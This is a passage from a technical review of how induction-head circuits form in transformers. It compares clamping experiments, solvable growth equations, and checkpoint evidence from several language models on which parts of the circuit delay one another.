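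**Attention to the previous token.** Singh and colleagues fixed the attention of one first-layer head so that every position attended only to the one before it. The head still had to learn what to write. Fixing the attention made little difference, so learning where the previous-token head should attend is not what delays training. Researchers often use this attention pattern to follow the circuit's development, so the result is a reason to be careful with such progress measures.

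Fixing a different head, or several, moved the transition slightly earlier or later. But fixing all eight first-layer heads slowed training severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, and their tests on the finished network support this:

| First-layer heads switched off | Accuracy with second-layer attention preserved | Accuracy with second-layer values preserved |
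|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The three previous-token heads hardly matter once the second layer attends to the right tokens, so they mainly help with matching. The other five heads contribute to the values that the second layer copies. Forcing all eight to attend to the previous token therefore supplies the part of the circuit needed for matching but impairs the part needed for copying.

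**Clamping the whole first-layer step** also supplies the content that the previous-token head should write. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the program first gives the second layer A A 0 B A. Each of the middle three positions holds the token that came before it, as it would after a perfect previous-token head. The first position keeps its A because nothing comes before it, and the last keeps its A because it is the query. The program records where the second layer attends, then runs that layer again on the original sequence with the recorded attention, so that the head copies from the real labels.

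In the altered sequence, A appears at positions 1, 2 and 5, so a head that matches on content alone attends to all three. This does little harm, because positions 1 and 5 of the original sequence contain characters rather than labels, and the copying part can learn to ignore them. The wrong label, at position 4, doesn't match.

The researchers supply both the first-layer step and matching by setting Head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. Only copying is left to learn, and the loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off, as it does when a single number is learned alone.

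**Copying.** Head 3 computes a score for each of the two labels before the softmax turns scores into attention. In this clamp, those two scores directly become the network's scores for the two labels at the output, and the program rules out the other three labels. If Δ is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, then

loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

When Δ is zero, the loss is log 2, the level of the ordinary plateau. A small increase in Δ lowers the loss by half the increase, so the short plateau must come from the difficulty of changing Δ. Δ increases reliably only if the first layer stores the preceding token and the second layer compares it with the query, and neither step helps much without the other.

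The last clamp supplies both the first-layer step and copying, leaving only the second layer's queries and keys to learn. Singh and colleagues call the result "more exponential", which is weaker than what they say about copying alone. Some slowness at the start would not be surprising, because the attention score is a product of a query and a key, and each has to be useful for the other to matter.

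### From five curves to three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues interpret these curves with their three-vector model. In that model, learning one part alone gives a smooth curve, while learning two or more together gives a jump. Copying gives a smooth curve when learned alone, so they treat it as a single part. When they supply copying and the network has to learn the rest, a jump remains, so the rest must contain at least two interacting parts. Supplying the first layer as well makes the curve nearly smooth. The two parts must therefore be the first-layer step and the second layer's matching.

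This groups the five computations described earlier into three subcircuits:

- **First layer:** attending to the previous token and writing it forward.
- **Matching:** reading queries and keys from the right parts of the residual stream and comparing them.
- **Copying:** reading values from the right parts and turning the attended label into a prediction.

Researchers usually attributed the delay before the induction head appears to the first two parts, and many had assumed that copying was easy to learn. The clamping experiments suggest that copying accounts for much of the delay.

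The evidence for the first-layer subcircuit is the weakest because none of the five clamps leaves it to learn alone, so it could contain two interacting parts of its own. The clamp on the whole first-layer step also simplifies the second layer's input. In an ordinary network, each label's position holds the label and the preceding character added together in one vector of 64 numbers, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp presents them one at a time, so some of its benefit may come from making reading easier for the other two subcircuits.

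*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) provides independent evidence that an induction circuit needs three parts at once. It describes a trained model in terms of four directions in the space of its weights, one of which handles memorised answers. Keeping only the other three gives an accuracy of 75% on problems that require the context, compared with 77% for the intact model. With any two of those three, accuracy is 5% or lower. These results come from removing parts of a finished model, so they don't show how the parts affected each other's growth.

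The shapes of the clamped curves don't establish this either. If the three parts grew independently and the loss depended on their product, supplying two of them would still give a smooth curve, and supplying one could still leave a jump. The speed of learning is better evidence. If the parts were independent, the slowest one would take about as long to learn alone as the whole circuit does. But Singh and colleagues find that the subcircuits they isolate learn much faster than the full network. So each part must be slow in ordinary training partly because of the state of the others, unless the clamps made it easier to learn in some other way.

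The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the finding as the interaction of "three independent" subcircuits, which misses their dependence on each other. Researchers can study the subcircuits separately, but if they were independent, there would be little reason for each to learn so much faster when the others work perfectly from the start of training.

Reddy's chain, in which copying forms first and the rest follows, is also consistent with this test. In his equations, copying starts slowly because the correct label gets only 1/17 of the attention, the same share as every other item. If it got all of the attention, as under the matching clamp, the initial training signal for copying would be about 22 times as strong. The model would then learn copying quickly under the clamp and slowly in ordinary training, even though copying can start without the other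 parts.

### Partly finished matching

In ordinary training, each part of the circuit improves while the others are still poor, so Singh and colleagues also tried imperfect versions of the matching clamp. They fixed one second-layer head at a chosen induction strength, with all its attention on the two labels, and let the other heads learn.

At full strength, the loss followed the smooth curve. As the strength decreased, the loss fell more slowly but still smoothly, and at zero the usual plateau and jump returned. There was no sign that matching had to reach a threshold before it became useful.

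A simple calculation shows why. Let *s* be the fixed strength and ξ the strength of copying, as in Reddy's model. If this head alone determines the answer, then with five possible labels

loss = log[1 + exp(−ξ*s*) + 3 exp(−ξ(1 + *s*)/2)].

The first exponential is for the wrong label in the context, and the second is for the three labels that don't appear there.

| Fixed strength *s* | Initial push on ξ | Loss when ξ = 5 |
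|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.81 |

Weaker matching makes the loss fall more slowly because copying gets a smaller gradient and each improvement in copying reduces the loss by less. Only the first effect is coupling between the parts' growth. The second would slow the fall in the loss even if copying improved at the same speed at every matching strength, so the graded curves are weaker evidence for coupled growth than they look. With *s* at zero, the loss can't fall below log 2 however good copying becomes, so any further improvement has to come from the other heads.

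At a strength of −1, where the head attends only to the wrong label, the curve became smooth again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one. Singh and colleagues call this an "anti-induction" head. Such heads sometimes appear in ordinary training when there are only two possible labels and ruling out the wrong one is enough. With five labels, the network also has to rule out the three that are absent from the context. Singh and colleagues suggest that these heads don't appear naturally with more than two labels because imperfect versions, such as a strength of −0.8, work less reliably on new pairs of labels. Some ways of completing the circuit may therefore be possible but hard to find through training.

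### More characters delay matching, and more labels delay copying

Making the task more varied delays the transition. If Singh and colleagues double the number of labels from five to ten, for example, the number of different sequences rises from 78,400 to 352,800. The ordinary loss curve shows the delay but not which part of the circuit is responsible, so they repeated the clamping experiments on each version of the task:

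| Change to the task | Matching alone | Copying alone | Matching and copying together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | Slower | About the same | Slower |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Slower |

They conclude that more characters delay the transition by delaying matching, and that more labels delay it by delaying copying. This makes sense because matching has to tell the characters apart and copying has to tell the labels apart. An experiment that supplied only the first layer could not separate these two causes, because both changes would slow the rest of the circuit.

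Half of this table follows almost directly from how the clamps work. The copying clamp rules out every label that isn't in the context, so having thirteen such labels instead of three hardly affects the second layer. The matching clamp sends attention to the correct label whatever the characters are, so the number of characters can affect copying only through what the first layer adds to the labels' positions. The two slowdowns are more informative because the clamps did not guarantee them.

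The effect of the number of labels is also a little less consistent than the other effects. From some initializations, the ordinary network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10. Singh and colleagues still suggest, though they did not test it, that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models because the model would have more tokens to learn to copy.

### Why checkpoints show a jump for every part

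A method similar to clamping can test part of the circuit at a checkpoint. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect induction attention, and measured the loss. The loss shows how well copying would work at that point in training if matching were perfect. They did the same with perfect attention to the previous token, which tests the rest of the circuit.

Both these progress measures jumped during training. When the researchers supplied the same attention patterns from the start, the copying measure changed smoothly and only the other measure jumped.

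As in the three-vector model, the two methods test weights with different histories. At a checkpoint, the copying weights have trained alongside poor matching, and supplying perfect attention during the measurement can't undo the effect of the weak gradients they received earlier. In a clamped run, they have trained with perfect attention since the first step. A jump at the checkpoints could therefore mean either that a part is hard to learn or that its progress depended on the other parts developing first.

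Singh and colleagues prefer clamping for this reason, and it is the better method for finding out which parts delay each other. But progress measures still accurately describe ordinary runs. If copying improves abruptly in such a run, the abruptness is real, even if copying would have developed smoothly with perfect attention. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, describes the transition as "the simultaneous learning of three smoothly evolving sub-circuits". That smoothness was observed in the clamped runs, so it doesn't show that the parts grow steadily during the plateau of an ordinary run.

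Clamping also takes more compute per step than a progress measure, because it needs training as well as measurement. Singh and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much. But their clamped networks learned so quickly that the runs took less time overall than ordinary ones. If that held for larger models, clamping could even take less compute overall.

### Building previous-token information into the architecture

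Two years earlier, Olsson and colleagues had supplied part of the circuit in a different way, with the mixed keys described earlier. The formula for this "smeared key" architecture is

new key at *j* = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first position keeps its ordinary key.

Suppose a text contains A, then B, and later A again. Let *m* be how strongly the head's query for A matches its ordinary key for A, and assume that different tokens don't match. The head then gives the first A a score of σ(α)*m* and B a score of (1 − σ(α))*m*. It attends mainly to B, as an induction head should, only if σ(α) is below one half. Training can achieve this by changing the single number α, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn a previous-token head.

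Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting change in when models begin to learn from their context is evidence that studying a finished model can't provide. Removing an induction head from a trained model shows that the model needs the head at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanism could still change during training.

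Smeared keys supply more than attention to the previous token. The same key matrix reads both tokens, so the previous token arrives in a form that the head can already compare with its query. This could explain why smeared keys make the transition happen earlier in deeper models, even though perfect attention to the previous token makes little difference. Smeared keys are closer to the clamp on the whole first-layer step, which also speeds up training. Together, the two experiments suggest that the hard part of building a previous-token head is storing the token where the next layer can use it.

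The parts of a smeared-key head still depend on each other. B's lead in score over the first A is (1 − 2σ(α))*m*, the product of two factors that the head has to learn. The larger one factor is, the more a change in the other affects the lead.

Olsson and colleagues' experiment is less precise than a clamp because it changes what every head can compute throughout training, and a head could use information about neighbouring tokens for purposes other than induction. But the experiment has the advantage of using language models trained on ordinary text, with all their heads free to develop.

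### How much the clamps change the problem

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their first-layer clamp makes the task easier, but they chose it because a jump that remains in an easier task is stronger evidence that the remaining parts interact. That argument is sound, but it doesn't cover cases where a clamp removes the jump. The clamp may have done so by making the remaining work easy rather than by leaving only one part to learn. The nearly smooth curve for matching is open to this objection because it comes from a run with two clamps at once.

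Copying depends on several trained parts, even though its loss curve is smooth. The network turns each label into a vector with learned weights, multiplies that vector by a value matrix and an output matrix, and converts the result into a prediction. All of these parts have to work together, yet the loss has no plateau, probably because their random starting weights are large enough. The number three is therefore best understood as the number of parts that delayed each other's learning in this network, from these starting weights. A network with a different architecture or smaller starting weights might have more.

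Copying already seems to work on the ordinary log 2 plateau, so it is unclear why supplying it shortens the wait so much. One possible explanation is that the first-layer heads, which contribute directly to the output before the transition, account for the apparent copying, and copying in Head 3 could still be weak. Another is that the clamp does more than supply copying. It turns Head 3's scores into the answer without passing them through the softmax, which gives matching a direct signal that it never gets in ordinary training. A clamp that kept the softmax and fixed only what Head 3 does with the label it attends to would help separate these explanations.

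The experiments also leave out some of the competition in ordinary training, because the task has only one good solution and the clamps concentrate on one induction head. In their later study of competing strategies, Singh and colleagues found that the second-layer heads kept copying labels after the network had stopped relying on induction, and that a one-layer network could learn the strategy that took over. When the data allow such a strategy, copying can improve without any previous-token head, so it may already be well developed by the time the rest of the induction circuit forms. Supplying copying from the start might then save much less time.

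These experiments all help the circuit, and none of them blocks just one part while leaving the others free to learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* suppresses induction throughout training by leaving tokens out of the loss, but this weakens the training signal for every part of the circuit, so it can't show which part depends on which. The graded clamp at strength zero comes closer because it prevents one head from matching, but the other second-layer heads were still free to learn and formed their own induction circuit.

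## Which part of the circuit forms first

Researchers can derive the order in which the parts form without relying on checkpoints if the model is simple enough to solve. Muşat and colleagues did this for a network that learns all its parts at once and found that copying forms first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. Other theories put the previous-token head before matching, but their models are mostly trained one layer at a time, so the training procedure at least partly determines that order.

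### Nineteen adjustable numbers

In Muşat and colleagues' task, each sequence has *N* items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item, whose label the network must supply. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network can't memorise pairs. The position vectors are random too, but a label's position vector is always its item's with the two halves swapped. A first-layer head can use this fixed relation to learn to attend from a label to its item.

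The network has two layers with one attention head each, followed by an output matrix. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. With vectors of 32 numbers, the network has 28,672 weights.

The proof that only 19 numbers can change uses symmetry. If the data have no preferred direction, rotating every item and label vector in the same way leaves the set of possible sequences, and therefore the average gradient, unchanged. But this rotation also rotates the gradient for each block of weights, so that gradient must look the same after every rotation. For blocks that connect items and labels with each other, only multiples of the identity matrix, which scale vectors without turning them, meet this condition, so each of these blocks can change by only one number. Blocks that connect positions have two numbers,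 because they can also swap the halves, and blocks that connect tokens with positions stay at zero. This leaves three numbers in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output matrix.

The argument requires weights that start at exactly zero and gradients averaged over all possible data. When Muşat and colleagues trained on ordinary random batches, the final weights still had the predicted structure. They also trained a more conventional transformer, with separate queries and keys and random starting weights. The three connections of the induction circuit dominated its weights.

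When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit emerged only slightly sooner. This change removed possible obstacles without supplying any part of the circuit, so it should have made the wait much shorter if an earlier solution had been causing it. The result is therefore evidence against reorganization in this setting, but the task leaves out rival solutions that might have been an obstacle, such as memorised pairs.

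### How each part gets started

Muşat and colleagues then studied the three remaining numbers on their own. They note that these correspond exactly to the three in Reddy's model, so Reddy's letters can serve here too: β for attention to the previous token, α for matching and ξ for copying. (Their own paper swaps α and β and writes γ for ξ.) They assume that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the final item always repeats the item in the last pair. The network then follows these equations:

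*a* = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2*N* − 2)

*s* = exp(α*a*)

attention to the correct label = *s* / (*s* + 2*N* − 1)

loss = ξ²(*s*² + 2*N* − 1) / (*s* + 2*N* − 1)² − 2ξ*s* / (*s* + 2*N* − 1) + 1

As before, *a* is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to its item. The loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the correct label's vector.

Muşat and colleagues count a part as formed when its number first reaches 1/2. They prove that copying forms first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Copying takes time proportional to *N*, and the other two take time proportional to *N*².

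Copying can start by itself because the average that untrained attention returns includes the correct label. While attention stays even, the equations reduce to dξ/d*t* = (1 − ξ)/*N*, so ξ reaches 1/2 after about 0.69*N* units of time and then levels off near 1. This lowers the loss only from 1 to 1 − 1/(2*N*), or 0.97 with 16 pairs, before the loss plateaus. The best value of ξ is also 1 once attention is perfect, so the finished circuit can reuse the copying learned for the first, crude solution.

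Matching can start once copying works, because attending more to the correct label now improves the output. Even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item at the position of its label, and the network can use this trace to find the correct label. Later positions receive even fainter traces of the same item, because they average over more tokens. The initial speed of matching is about 1/(2*N*²). One factor of *N* comes from the small share of attention that the correct label starts with, and the other from the faintness of the trace.

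**Previous-token attention** has no use until the second layer reads what the first layer stores. Its speed follows from the speed of matching:

dβ/d*t* = α(1 − *a*) dα/d*t*

β doesn't change while α is zero, and it grows more slowly than α as long as α is below 1, so it reaches 1/2 last. Edelman and colleagues' two gradient steps on Markov chains followed the same order, with matching improving before the first layer learned to attend to the preceding token.

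Muşat and colleagues say that the last part forms quickly because the other two create a strong gradient. Their proof doesn't establish this, since it only shows that the last wait is at most some multiple of *N*². Solving the equations for long contexts shows that matching forms at a time of about 0.96*N*² and previous-token attention at about 1.71*N*², so the second wait is more than three-quarters as long as the first.

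### Doubling the context

With 16 pairs in the context, copying reaches 1/2 at about time 11, matching at 260 and previous-token attention at 450. With 32 pairs, the times are about 22, 1,000 and 1,800. Doubling the context doubles the time for copying and roughly quadruples the times for matching and previous-token attention, so the gap between copying and the other parts widens as contexts get longer.

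Muşat and colleagues measured these times in networks trained with different numbers of pairs, and the results agreed with the theory. They suggest, but did not test, that the finding might explain why data favor in-context learning when the same items recur in clusters. Clustering puts related items closer together, which could act like a shorter context.

### The order depends on what counts as formed

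A weight of 1/2 has little effect on attention when there are many tokens to choose from. With 16 pairs, the equations give approximately this course of training:

| Time | Matching weight | Previous-token weight | Label's attention to its item | Final item's attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 0.97 |
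| 600 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 17% | 4% | 0.94 |
| 620 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 52% | 13% | 0.7 |
| 625 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 77% | 42% | 0.1 |

Muşat and colleagues define the induction head as having emerged once all three weights pass 1/2, which happens at time 450. At that point, the final item still gives the correct label about 3% of its attention, the same as in an untrained network, and the loss has barely moved. The transition itself comes about 170 time units later. So for most of the plateau, the weights make hidden progress that would barely show up in attention scores.

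The order of the last two parts also reverses during training. The previous-token weight overtakes the matching weight when both are about 2.25, so if a part counted as formed once its weight reached 3, previous-token attention would form ahead of matching. Attention patterns would show the same reversed order, because labels give half their attention to their items well before the final item gives half its attention to the correct label.

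Lower thresholds exaggerate the original order. In their experiments, Muşat and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 1/2 for these two weights to show the separation more clearly. For long contexts, previous-token attention takes more than four times as long as matching to reach 0.1, but less than twice as long to reach 1/2.

### Training one layer at a time

*Birth of a Transformer* finds the same order with a different method. Its sequences resemble character-level Shakespeare text, except that certain trigger characters are always followed by an output character chosen anew for each sequence. Freezing some of the weights for the first 300 steps confirmed that the output matrix can learn by itself and that the key and query weights learn nothing until it has. Once the output matrix had learned, it was easier to train the second layer with the first frozen than to train the first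 with the second frozen. Training both layers together seemed to work better than training either alone.

The paper also proves that three gradient steps can build the circuit, the first on the output matrix, the second on matching and the third on previous-token attention. The procedure imposes this order, but if the weights start at zero and each part gets one step, no other order would change all three. The gradient for matching is zero until the output matrix has changed, and the gradient for previous-token attention is zero until both have changed. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) trains the same three matrices from zero and imposes the same order, from the output down to the first layer.

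In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024), the circuit forms in the opposite order. Each sequence comes from its own random Markov chain, or from a more general process in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. Copying is perfect from the start. The first stage of training changes only the first layer, and the second changes only matching.

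The first layer provably learns to attend to the right token. Its gradient depends on how much information each earlier token carries about the current one. In a Markov chain, the preceding token carries the most, because older tokens affect the current one only through it. After the second stage of training, the loss is close to the lowest possible value.

The proof holds matching fixed during the first stage, so it does not show that the first layer would form before matching if both could change. Nichani and colleagues start matching at a small positive value because the first layer's gradient is proportional to that value and would otherwise be zero. Their result therefore agrees with Muşat and colleagues that previous-token attention needs some matching before it can learn. In Nichani and colleagues' experiments, a fuller model with all weights starting at zero also learned the expected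 circuit, so the network doesn't need the small positive starting value.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extended this approach to sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. They added a feed-forward network that selects which of those tokens to use. They trained this selector first, then the first attention layer, then matching in the second attention layer. They say they separated the stages mainly to simplify the analysis. They expect the same order when everything trains together, because the selector converges exponentially fast, the first layer more slowly and matching slowest of all. They report that joint training gave similar results.

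Their convergence rates are weaker evidence about which part starts first. Each rate is calculated as if the other parts stayed fixed, but the speed of the first two stages is proportional to the initial strength of matching, so they would speed up if matching grew during them. In the third stage, the matching weight grows quickly at first and slows down only when it is already large, so matching may come last partly because it takes so long to finish.

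The starting point also favors the first layer. Chen and colleagues start each first-layer head with a preference for a different recent token, which they describe as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. But the condition in their theorem requires each head to give its preferred token more than 95% of its attention from the beginning, so the first layer has little left to learn.

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) studied a target with one part that depends on the last three tokens and another that requires an induction head. They prove that the network partly learns the short pattern first, stays on a plateau, and then changes abruptly to the induction solution. They attribute the delay to the way attention depends on its parameters and to how much each part of the target contributes. Their result concerns the order in which the network learns two ways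 of predicting, so it doesn't settle whether matching or previous-token attention forms first. Muşat and colleagues class this work among studies of staged, layer-by-layer training.

| Work | Order | Source of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Copying, matching, previous-token attention | Proved with all three learning together |
| *Birth of a Transformer* | Copying, matching, previous-token attention | Suggested by freezing experiments, imposed in the proof |
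| Nichani and colleagues | Previous-token attention, matching | Imposed, with copying supplied |
| Chen and colleagues | Selector, first-layer attention, matching | Imposed, with some support from joint training |
| Wang and colleagues | Short patterns, induction | Proved for whole solutions, not for the circuit's parts |

### Why the theories disagree

Much of the conflict disappears if we set aside the cases where the order was imposed. Nichani and colleagues show that the first layer can learn before matching is strong. This is compatible with Muşat and colleagues' result that the first layer does not do so when it and matching compete from zero.

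Starting weights explain some of the remaining difference. In Muşat and colleagues' equations, previous-token attention grows more slowly than matching while the matching weight is below 1, but can grow faster when the weight is above 1. A small head start for matching, like the one Nichani and colleagues use, would therefore not reverse the order. Starting with first-layer heads that already attend to the right tokens, as Chen and colleagues do, reverses it from the beginning.

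The number of tokens competing for attention also matters. In Muşat and colleagues' model, the first layer has to pick one item out of the whole context, and with 16 pairs the correct label initially gives its item only about 3% of its attention. Chen and colleagues restrict the first layer to a short window of recent tokens. With the window of three tokens in their simulation, even a head that attended uniformly would give each one a third of its attention. The second layer would then have a much stronger trace to match against, and improving the first layer's attention would help much less.

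Perhaps the most important difference is whether attending to the previous token is useful by itself. It isn't in Muşat and colleagues' task, because the pairs are random and knowing which item came before a label helps only if the second layer can match it. In ordinary text, a record of the preceding word helps to predict the next one even without an induction head, so a previous-token head can form for reasons unrelated to induction. This may be why Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads begin to form before induction heads in their small language model. The mixed target in *How Transformers Get Rich* could also make attending to the previous token useful by itself, since part of the target depends on recent tokens.

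### What the order says about the three views

A fixed order doesn't show that the parts depend on each other. Three independent parts with different learning speeds would also finish in the same order every time, as conjunctive completion allows. The growth equations are more informative because they show what would happen if one part could not form:

| Part held at its starting value | Effect on the others in Muşat and colleagues' equations |
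|---|---|
| Copying | Matching and previous-token attention never start |
| Matching | Copying still forms, but previous-token attention never starts |
| Previous-token attention | Copying still forms, and matching continues much more slowly |

In the last case, with 16 pairs, the loss would take roughly 9,000 units of time to halve, compared with about 620 in the normal case. Even this slow route exists only because the final item always repeats the item in the last pair, so the correct label is the only position that holds a trace of that item. The parts therefore depend on one another in this model.

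They also rule out the symmetric version of coupled growth, in which no part can start alone. Copying starts by itself and is nearly complete within the first tenth of the wait. Matching and previous-token attention fit coupled growth much better. Combining their two growth rates gives

β + (exp(β) − 1)/(2*N* − 2) = α²/2,

so the strength of either one fixes the strength of the other throughout training. Once both are large enough, they speed each other up, and the loss drops. The model is therefore a chain at the start and a coupled pair for most of the plateau.

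The order in which the parts form is weak evidence about reorganization. In this model, a crude solution forms before the induction circuit, as we would expect under reorganization, but it would also form first if it did nothing to delay the circuit.

The order in which the parts form also doesn't identify which one causes the delay, or which one to supply to shorten it. Previous-token attention forms last here, but supplying it in finished form would make matching start 31 times as fast with 16 pairs. Supplying copying would save only about 16 of the 620 units. But in Reddy's model, which has the same order, the long wait is for copying. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, however, copying was quick to learn once the other parts worked.

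## Whether the same holds in language models

A language model's loss falls throughout early training as the model learns which words are common and which tend to follow each other. Olsson and colleagues saw the transition only as a bump in that falling curve, so it has no plateau in which to look for hidden progress. Researchers can instead ask whether the parts of the circuit improve before the model gets better at copying.

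In models trained on ordinary text, previous-token heads can also form for reasons unrelated to induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* gives the example of joining words that are split into several tokens.

### Dates from three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares three models that use about one billion weights for each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their weights for every token, while OLMoE 1B-7B selects from about seven billion. The test sequences are random tokens in which the pair A B appears once and A appears again later. Each head's score is its attention from the second A to B, divided by a baseline for the other positions. A head that scores at least 50 counts as an induction head. A similar score for attention to the preceding token identifies previous-token heads.

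| Training tokens at | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint examined | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Three induction heads (ratio of 50) | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Thirty previous-token heads (ratio of 30) | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |

OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but did not reach the milestone of thirty previous-token heads until 117 billion. An induction head may need only one previous-token head, so this order does not mean that the induction heads formed before the previous-token heads they depend on. OLMo could have had one excellent previous-token head at 5 billion tokens and gained the other 29 later. The three induction heads suggest that something was already storing the preceding token by 23 billion tokens. Many of the later previous-token heads may have nothing to do with induction.

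The ties in the other two models are also weak evidence about the order. OLMoE had already passed both milestones by its first public checkpoint. Pythia passed both somewhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but the study used no checkpoints between those points. A separate measurement in the same paper found a Pythia head with an induction ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so at least one induction head formed well before the milestone. The paper also gives inconsistent dates for the first heads. In one table, a head from OLMo's final circuit passes the test at 2 billion tokens, but the text puts the first such head at about 10 billion.

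*Mechanistic Data Attribution* gives an idea of how close together the two kinds of head might form. The researchers retrained four smaller Pythia models, saved them often, and chose a window of training steps around the rise of one head of each kind:

| Model size (weights) | End of previous-token window | End of induction window |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Step 1,199 | Step 1,999 |
| 31 million | Step 1,099 | Step 1,199 |
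| 70 million | Step 899 | Step 999 |
| 160 million | Step 699 | Step 799 |

The previous-token window always ends first, usually by 100 steps. That is about 0.2 billion tokens, or one twenty-fifth of the gap between the two Pythia 1B checkpoints. The windows were chosen for analysis and don't measure when the heads formed, so they are weak evidence about the order. The same order did appear in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, which began to form previous-token heads first.

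### An early signal in a future induction head

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also describes a possible sign of hidden progress. It collects a head's output at the second A over 2,000 test sequences and calculates how many directions the outputs vary in. If σᵢ are the singular values of the collected outputs, which measure their size in each direction, then

*p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

participation ratio = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

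The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction, and it equals the number of directions if they spread evenly over several. For the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model, it rose well before the attention pattern appeared:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
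| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

At 0.54 billion tokens, however, the head gave B only a fifth of the baseline attention. Its outputs varied because it picked up different content from different sequences, mostly from the wrong place. The participation ratio then halved before the induction pattern became strong. The paper treats this ratio as a general sign of specialised computation, so the ratio can't identify induction heads by itself. The early rise shows that the head was changing, but not that it was getting closer to induction. For previous-token heads, the participation ratio and the attention pattern rose at the same checkpoint.

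### Early heads that retire or change jobs

The heads that perform induction at the end of training are often not the ones that first performed it. The paper measures the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both the first and final circuits by the number in at least one of them. This overlap is 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. OLMo kept all its early heads and added others, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest early heads.

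Whether a head still matters after losing the induction pattern depends on what it does next. Three early heads in Pythia became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the start of the text. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did no harm.

In OLMoE, one head's induction ratio fell from 156 to 1 as it switched to attending from the current token to that token's earlier occurrence. Removing this head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the models get only about 4–5% right on this test at that stage. Another OLMoE head had attended to earlier occurrences all along, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The paper treats finding the earlier occurrence as a step in the induction circuit. The standard circuit has no such step because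 its induction head attends directly to the token after the earlier occurrence, so these heads may support a different way of making the same prediction. Only OLMoE had early heads that changed function in this way, and each model had only one training run.

The turnover happens after the model has learned to copy, so it can't explain the original jump, even though it looks like reorganization. It also creates a problem for progress measures. One of Pythia's final induction heads was not part of the circuit when it first formed, but reached a ratio of 113 by the end. A researcher who followed only that head could mistake it for one that had been developing slowly since the beginning, when in fact it joined the circuit late.

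### Text that speeds or delays the heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates how much each piece of training text helps to form a particular head with an influence score:

influence of sample *z* ≈ −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*

Here *L*(*z*) is the loss on the sample *z*, and *f* measures how well the head performs. For an induction head, *f* is the log-probability of the correct copied token. For a previous-token head, it is the average attention to the preceding token. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The score is positive when a training step that lowers the loss on *z* would also improve the head.

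The researchers then retrained the models, either ignoring the most influential samples or repeating them. Ignoring up to about 10% of the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating a similar number made them form faster. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. In most cases, the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these changes.

The samples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database records and meaningless strings repeated many times. The top 10% of samples accounted for about half of the total influence. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores by 10–16% in the four models by the end of the training interval.

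In the smallest model, the induction score normally climbs between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The researchers made one of these additions earlier, inserting 100,000 artificial samples (about 98 batches of text) at step 900. Text the model sees before the usual rise can therefore affect how quickly the head forms. The result would be good evidence of hidden progress if the score stayed low right after the insertion and then rose early. If the score started rising during the insertion, the extra text may only have brought the visible transition forward.

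The paper goes further by claiming steady accumulation, in which the transition occurs spontaneously once the model has seen enough tokens. The even spread of influential samples over training is weak evidence for this. The published algorithm scores every sample with a single set of weights, so it would find an even spread in any well-shuffled dataset, even if the model's sensitivity to such text changed greatly during training. The experiments that swapped samples between periods tested only steps 1,400–1,500, when the head was already forming.

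Influence scores also can't show whether the parts of the circuit depend on each other. The calculation covers only the weights of the chosen head, so it leaves out the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. Within the induction head, it treats the weights that control attention and those that control copying as separate blocks and adds up their scores. A more direct test would be to repeat only the samples that help the previous-token head and check whether the induction head forms sooner.

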